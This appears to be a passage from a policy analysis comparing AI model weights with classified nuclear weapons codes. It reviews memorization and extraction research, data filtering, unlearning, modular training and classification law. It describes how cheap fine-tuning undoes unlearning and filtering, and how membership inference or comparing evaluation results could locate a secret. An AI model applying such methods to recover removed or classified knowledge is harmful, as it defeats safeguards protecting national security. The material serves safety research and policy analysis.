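Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on random sequences. Such data contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048 (2^11), so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704 bits. After training, the researchers calculated how many fewer bits someone would need to write down the sequences with the model's help than without it, and took the difference as the amount memorized.

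As the researchers added more sequences, the total stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per weight. By this estimate, a model with 8 billion weights could memorize 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. (The figures match only because a byte has eight bits. One of the paper's captions gives the capacity of a model with 6.86 million weights as 23.9 "MB", but its table gives about 25 million bits, or roughly 3 megabytes.)

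The models in this experiment had at most 20 million weights, so the 3.6 gigabyte figure extrapolates to a model 400 times larger. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used randomly assigned labels instead of random text and found a lower capacity of about 0.8 bits per weight, at which the same model would store 0.8 gigabytes. Neither figure is an upper limit, because ordinary training may not find the best way to store the data, as Morris and colleagues note, and the later experiment recorded only the most its models stored from the datasets it tried.

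Capacity also does not show what a model stored. A model with 8 billion weights has an estimated capacity of 3.6 gigabytes, more than four times the 806 megabytes that Orr reported in the Wen Ho Lee case. It could in principle hold all of Lee's files, or it could hold only unrelated text. Morris and colleagues put the training text of one such model at about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times its estimated capacity, and the capacity figure does not show which parts the model retained. Even a model with a tiny capacity could hold a secret, since a three-digit number takes only about ten bits.

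The researchers also ran extraction tests, which are more direct. They trained models on ordinary web text, prompted them with the first 32 tokens of a passage, and checked whether they continued it exactly. With very small training sets, the models completed every passage. As the training sets grew, the rate fell until it nearly matched the rate for passages the models had never seen. By then, the models were completing passages by predicting ordinary language well rather than remembering them.

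This result is reassuring about the average web page in a huge training set, but less so about a few thousand weapons reports. A laboratory would fine-tune on a small collection, perhaps passing over it several times, and its reports probably repeat the same important values. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, had carefully removed duplicates, and they stress how much this affects extraction rates.

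A model may also have been trained on a report that no one can extract from it. Morris and colleagues tested whether someone who already had a passage could tell that it was in the training data because the model predicted it unusually well. In some cases this worked very well (a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing), even though the models could not complete any of the passages. An adversary with a disputed document could use the same method to find out whether a weapons laboratory had chosen to train on it.

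Researchers disagree about what counts as memorization. Some earlier studies treated text as memorized if a suitable prompt made the model produce it. Morris and colleagues object that the right prompt can make a model produce almost anything, and that a model can answer an addition problem it has never seen. Part of this dispute does not matter to a classification officer, who is concerned only with the substance of an answer.

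The objection about prompts matters. A tester who tries every value from 0.01 to 0.99 and picks out 0.52 because she already knows it is right has learned nothing about the weights. A useful test would require the model to choose the value without a hint. Even if the model then failed to produce it, that would show only that one set of methods had failed, and someone may invent a better method after the laboratory has released the weights.

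### A small network that imitates a weapons code

Some simulations take months, so a laboratory might run a code many times, record the inputs and results, and train a small network to predict the results in a fraction of a second. Such a network can have very few weights and still contain the code's most important secret.

Suppose the code uses the adjusted μ of 0.52 per cm, and the laboratory trains a network with two weights, a and b, to predict the logarithm of the transmitted share for a slab of thickness x:

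ln(I/I0) = a + bx

For slabs of 5 cm and 10 cm, the code gives −2.6 and −5.2. The only line through both points has a = 0 and b = −0.52, so the second weight, b, is the negative of the classified value μ. In a larger network no single weight would equal μ, but a user could still work it out from the network's answers, as with a compiled program.

This is the clearest of the four cases because the network is much closer to a compressed data library than to a chatbot. It is derived from classified data, its content is easy to recover, and its only purpose is to produce classified results.

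The origin test also gives a sensible result when the training material is harmless. If the laboratory used an unclassified code, public data and an ordinary shielding wall, the same two-weight network would have b = −0.50, and anyone could publish it.

### A public model that infers a secret

A public model might work out a classified fact from open sources, as the government said Morland had. Zhang and Henderson argue that the model's answer may well be Restricted Data, and that the developer could be liable for communicating it. They suggest that the status of the weights depends on how the developer releases them.

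If the developer publishes the weights, and people can retrieve nuclear secrets from them, the model may be born secret from the moment the information entered it. Zhang and Henderson add that this might apply only to the weights responsible for the information. If the developer keeps the weights and can stop the model from revealing secrets, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret. They reason that a company can filter the answers from its own server but not those from a downloaded copy.

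The distinction is persuasive about who communicates a secret, but less so about which files contain one. The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data by subject, regardless of how well the holder guards it. If secrets can be recovered from published weights, an employee who can bypass the filter can recover them just as easily from an identical file on the company's server.

There is also no obvious way to classify only the weights responsible for a secret, because training spreads what a model learns across many weights that it uses for other things too. If a model infers the secret only when someone asks, there may be no stored secret to find. Zhang and Henderson raise, as a separate problem, the possibility that AI systems could reconstruct nuclear secrets through scientific research.

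Classification under the "born secret" doctrine is also not entirely automatic, because the regulation leaves the classification of private information to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy. A developer could reasonably argue that its weights are not Restricted Data until one of those officials classifies them. The government could answer that the regulation only identifies data that the Act had already made secret.

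To convict a developer of communicating Restricted Data, prosecutors would have to prove that the developer intended to injure the United States or had reason to believe the data would be used to do so. Zhang and Henderson note that the judge in the Progressive case seemed to infer this from the article's danger. They suggest that a court might treat AI companies' public warnings about nuclear risks as evidence of what the companies knew.

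Two differences weaken the comparison. Before going to court, the Energy Department told the magazine's editors that the article contained secrets. A developer who warns about nuclear risks in general may not know that its model can produce a particular classified fact, though one who released a model after the department identified a problem would be in a position much more like the magazine's. The case also concerned an injunction, not a criminal conviction.

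### The First Amendment

The constitutional objections apply mainly to private models, since a weapons laboratory has no free-speech right to publish its own classified weights. American courts rarely allow prior restraints, which are government orders that stop publication in advance. The order against The Progressive was a prior restraint, but the case ended early, so it is a weak precedent for either side.

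*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If so, the government could more freely restrict a file of weights than a paper explaining how to train the model. But Mark and Scher also conclude that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, and that restricting the release of open models would be an administrative one. *The open weight paradox* sees stronger protection for published weights and considers the courts' decisions on computer code as speech a real barrier to controlling them.

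An order limited to one dangerous capability would be easier to defend than one covering an entire general model, since most of the model's uses have nothing to do with weapons. But it would be harder to carry out, because the developer would have to remove that capability and leave the rest of the model intact.

Courts could also have less time to act than they did in 1979. The government learned of Morland's article weeks before publication, and the editors waited for the courts. The Act allows an injunction against someone about to violate it, but once a developer has posted weights online, thousands of people may have copies before a judge sees the request.

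Zhang and Henderson therefore want the government to set clear thresholds before release and to give smaller developers a formal way to have their models evaluated. The thresholds would be hard to publish because a precise list of questions that a model must not answer correctly would come close to being a list of secrets. Cleared staff would probably have to test the models and tell developers only whether each model had passed. Even those results could help a developer locate a secret. If it submitted two versions that differed only in what they knew about one subject, and only one passed, the secret would probably concern that subject.

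## How model weights differ from weapons codes

A laboratory can delete the secret tables and input decks from many weapons codes and still have a working solver. Model weights have no corresponding file to delete, so it is harder to produce a version that is safe to release. Weights also differ from codes in how easily a reviewer can read them, who uses and owns them, how much skill they require, how reliable they are and how long they last. Each difference weakens some existing controls or makes others more useful.

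### Separability

A developer who wants a model to lack a particular kind of knowledge can filter that knowledge out of the training data, or train on all the data and then apply "unlearning", which is further training meant to suppress the unwanted knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. They used biology questions as a proxy for knowledge about biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two words from a list, or 8.42% of the main training collection. The filtered models scored near chance on one version of the questions and about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

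*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone could undo this filtering for less than $100 of computing. The paper's largest model trained without viral proteins regained its performance after fine-tuning on them, which cost $47 to $79.

Both attacks require the removed data, and outsiders can't download classified weapons reports the way they can download biology papers or viral protein sequences. Filtering should therefore protect classified facts much better than it protects dangerous knowledge that is already public. If a laboratory never trains a model on the reports, fine-tuning can't recover their contents from the weights, although the model might still infer some of them.

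Unlearning is a much weaker protection than filtering the training data, because the model has already learned the secret. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a method that scrambles a trained model's processing of an unwanted subject. It quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text, whereas filtering remained effective. A thief might therefore recover secrets from a laboratory's "cleaned" model without having seen a classified document.

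Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless test topic and removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was one 30th. The model filtered word by word needed 13 times as much fine-tuning to recover medical knowledge as a model that had unlearned it.

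Two other experiments compared how many tokens were needed to restore a removed subject. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. During training they directed what it learned about biology into a small set of weights, which they then set to zero. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents, but every 50 steps they used some of them for a training step in reverse, which made the model worse at predicting medical text.

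| Method | Biology, 254 million weights (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine, 1.03 billion weights (Glarou and Jaggi) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering | 85 to 92 million tokens | 0.10 million |
| Unlearning | 13 million | 0.15 million, after filtering as well |
| Removable weights | 92 million | Not tested |
| Reverse steps during training | Not tested | 2.09 million |

The columns are not comparable because the researchers used different texts and settings. Even the best result in the second column is small. Glarou and Jaggi trained on 20.6 billion tokens, about 20 per weight, so an attacker could undo the protection with 0.01% as much text. Newer unlearning methods have not solved the problem either. The method in *BLADE* (2026) became less effective after one round of fine-tuning on the forgotten material.

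Removable weights are the closest equivalent to a code's detachable data library. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model a separate module for each of four subjects, including nuclear physics. Switching off a module had nearly the same effect as training a new model without that subject. One training run replaced five, so the method took a fifth of the computing. It also removed more of the model's ability in those subjects when the researchers labeled only half the training data. Conventional filtering left the model as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for the modular method.

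A laboratory could use this design to enforce need to know. A single model with one module for each Sigma category could serve users with any combination of authorizations.

Removing a module would not necessarily declassify the rest of the model. In the nuclear physics experiment, text on the special subjects also changed the shared weights about half the time. If officials judged weights by their origin, the shared part would still be Restricted Data. Shilov and colleagues' method is better suited to keeping the rest unclassified, because text labeled as biology never directly changes the other weights. But it slowed training by about 5%, and they tested it only on small models. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible when wanted and unwanted capabilities overlap, as reactor physics and weapons physics do.

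A laboratory can avoid much of the problem by keeping secrets out of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. This is a weakness if anyone can find such passages, but the researchers suggest that a developer could keep them in a database that only trusted users can access. The database would then correspond to a weapons code's secret data library, and the model to its solver.

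Sensitive knowledge is hard to separate from the rest of a model, which weakens any plan to declassify the model by editing it and strengthens the case for controlling what goes into training. Weapons codes are not perfectly separable either. Younger argued that much of a design code's value lies in its combination of approximations, which deleting a table would not remove. The Energy Department's 1997 reviewers would have kept existing classified codes classified rather than try to remove their sensitive content.

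### Legibility

A reviewer can read the 20 lines that a programmer changed in a weapons code. Nobody can list the knowledge in a file of model weights, so reviewers have to test the model, and a model can pass a test while containing the knowledge that the test was meant to detect.

Comparing two models' outputs can miss a difference in how quickly they relearn a removed skill. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on text in both languages until their outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. They found the same effect when they removed multiplication and division.

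Ordinary benchmarks may be even less informative. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, note that existing unlearning tests do not include active attempts to extract the removed information. The tests also leave out harmless questions close to the removed subject, so they can miss damage to legitimate uses.

Lee and colleagues made unlearning harder to reverse by training a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate a model that had undergone unlearning. The new network resisted relearning much better than the model it imitated, in some cases about as well as a model that had never seen the unwanted data. A laboratory might try to make a releasable copy of a classified model this way.

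But a weapons secret may be a single number rather than a large body of knowledge like Korean. In the shielding example, the copy would be unsafe if even one of the answers it imitated revealed that μ was 0.52 rather than 0.50. Staff would have to review the answers as well as the finished copy.

Because model weights are hard to read, reviewing them is a weaker basis for releasing them. Records of the training data are therefore more valuable, since reviewers can read those even if they can't read the weights. The records can't settle everything, however, because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says, researchers do not yet fully understand how training data lead to particular capabilities.

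Source code is also hard to review. In a program as long as MCNP, the constant 0.52 would look like any other number to a reviewer who didn't know where it came from. However, someone can alter the constant, rerun the program and see which results change. Researchers can alter a model's weights too, but they can't trace a secret to a single weight.

### Generality

A weapons design code has a small group of cleared users, while a commercial AI model may serve millions of people, most of whom will never ask about nuclear physics. The Albuquerque Journal reported that up to 15,000 scientists were to have access to OpenAI's models on Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer, which is a lot for a classified machine but very few for a chatbot.

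The effects of classifying a model also depend on how many other models derive from it. If a laboratory fine-tunes a commercial model on classified reports, officials need to classify only that version and any derived from it. But if officials decide that the original commercial model contains Restricted Data, the decision could cover every version derived from it, including one that only translates weather reports. The developer would have to withdraw products that people use for ordinary work, and owners of downloaded copies might not know that they held anything classified.

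A model's generality thus weakens the case for full classification and favors controls on particular uses, such as refusing certain questions or giving only approved users access to a nuclear physics module. MCNP supports this conclusion, since it is also general-purpose and the government chose to license it rather than classify it. But screening users by intended use would be harder for a commercial chatbot. RSICC can ask an engineer what she wants to calculate, while few chatbot customers could describe all their future questions in advance.

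### Skill and reliability

Someone who steals a transport code still has to describe a problem correctly, choose suitable data and recognize a bad result. A language model can help a beginner with all of these by explaining error messages, suggesting what to check next and answering follow-up questions.

The old controls relied partly on the assumption that untrained people could do little with a code. Goad thought that only a group already heavily involved in weapon design could benefit from Wen Ho Lee's tapes. A model weakens that assumption because it can help users who lack training. It also makes rules about technical assistance more relevant than rules about files, because a user can get this help without having the weights. An open transport code and a general chatbot could be more useful together than alone, but a regulator who examined them separately might find neither alarming.

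The effect is easy to exaggerate. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little if it only finds information that a person could find with the same search tool. A model also can't supply plutonium or the skill to machine it. Weapons codes contain expertise too, because their users benefit from approximations that experienced designers chose.

A beginner would also have trouble noticing when the model is wrong. Sandia National Laboratories says that language models tend to produce incorrect information, which makes them hard to use for high-consequence decisions. Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave some coherent but false medical answers, including one that called dry lips a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease.

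A small chance of error at each step can make a long calculation unreliable. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all 20 right only about 36% of the time. An expert could catch many of the mistakes, but then the user still needs an expert.

Weapons designers trust their codes because they have checked them against nuclear tests. This validation is a large part of what an adversary would gain by copying a code. Language models have not been validated in this way, so a copy of one is worth less to an adversary. This weakens the argument for protecting model weights as strictly as weapons codes.

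A model's answers are less reliable than a weapons code's, which strengthens the argument for protecting the laboratory's evaluations of the model, because a list showing which answers agree with test data would remove much of the uncertainty that makes the weights less useful. The gap in reliability narrows if the model can run a validated code and report the result. The codes are also reliable only for designs close to the tested ones.

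### Turnover

MCNP is almost 50 years old, and its recent major releases came about five years apart. Developers now replace AI models within months. Hammond told Sandia Lab News that NNSA also wants to "consistently retrain" models on classified data.

Carlson reports that a model with 8 billion weights in the three laboratories' shared project took 28 hours to train on about 2 billion tokens of scientific papers. A laboratory could therefore produce a new version every few days.

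The Director of the Office of Classification has 90 days to rule on a model version, and a laboratory that retrained its model every month could produce three newer versions in that time. Such rapid turnover weakens any control that requires a separate decision about each version, including RSICC's licensing. It favors automatic rules, such as giving each new version the same classification as its training data.

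A model trained on weapons data goes out of date before the secrets in it do. A weapon dimension in a five-year-old file is as classified as when the file was created. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models*, modernization programs at the weapons laboratories take more than a decade. A laboratory that retrained its model monthly for ten years would have 120 versions to guard or destroy. A commercial model trained only on public data loses value faster as competitors catch up, so a temporary restriction might be enough.

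### Ownership

The government paid for the weapons codes, so it could decide who received them. Private companies build most of the leading AI models. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* contrasts this with earlier technologies such as nuclear weapons and the internet, which were developed largely under the Defense Department.

The laboratories depend on these companies even for their own projects. Their shared model starts from Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron, whose weights anyone can download. Officials can restrict what the laboratories add, but they can't recall weights that are already public.

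Classification rules make privately owned information harder to classify than the government's own. Developers also have a reason not to ask whether their models contain nuclear secrets, since a company that reports a possible one could lose the right to sell its main product. Contracts and export rules therefore matter more, because they can apply to models the government doesn't own.

Contracts must also cover security at the company. CSIS warns that intruders could steal valuable data from a laboratory's partners without breaking into the laboratory.

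Private involvement in weapons work is not new, though. According to Carlson's slides, a subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia for NNSA, and the government controls its secrets there through a contract. DYNA3D also had private owners after Livermore put it in the public domain. With AI, however, companies own the general model before the laboratory begins its work.

### Laboratory-only and commercial models

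A model that a weapons laboratory trains on classified reports and keeps on its own network resembles a design code in that its users are cleared specialists, the government pays for the classified training, and its purpose is narrow. Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the shared-model project, told Sandia Lab News that commercial models often answer questions about NNSA's work poorly. The specialized training data would be the main reason to have the model, much as test data are for a weapons code.

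The seven differences therefore rank differently in importance for the two kinds of model. The ranks below are judgments, with 1 the most important.

| Difference | Laboratory-only model | Commercial model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separability | 1 | 2 |
| Legibility | 2 | 5 |
| Turnover | 3 | 6 |
| Reliability | 4 | 7 |
| Skill | 5 | 4 |
| Ownership | 6 | 3 |
| Generality | 7 | 1 |

Separability matters most to the laboratory because it determines whether a model trained on secrets can ever leave the classified network. Weights are also hard to interpret, so the laboratory can't prove that an attempt to remove the secrets worked. Turnover comes third because every retraining run creates another classified file. Reliability matters for any decision about a real weapon, but the laboratory can check a model's answers against its codes and test data. User skill and the model's origin matter less,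 because its users already have most of the necessary skill and the laboratory controls its own copy whoever built the original.

For a commercial model, generality is the most important difference because classification would affect so many people with no interest in weapons. Separability is nearly as important, since the model's other uses would hardly be an obstacle to classification if a developer could remove only the dangerous knowledge. Ownership is third because it limits what the government can order, and skill is fourth because many members of the public lack it. Legibility and turnover come next. They make testing harder, but a developer that hosts its model can keep monitoring it and correct mistakes after release. Reliability is the least important because developers are working to improve it for all their customers, so a control that depended on the model's errors would probably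 not work for long.

Someone who stole a model might have neither the weapons scientists' skill nor their test data. The model's help to an inexperienced user and its mistakes would therefore matter much more than they would at the laboratory.
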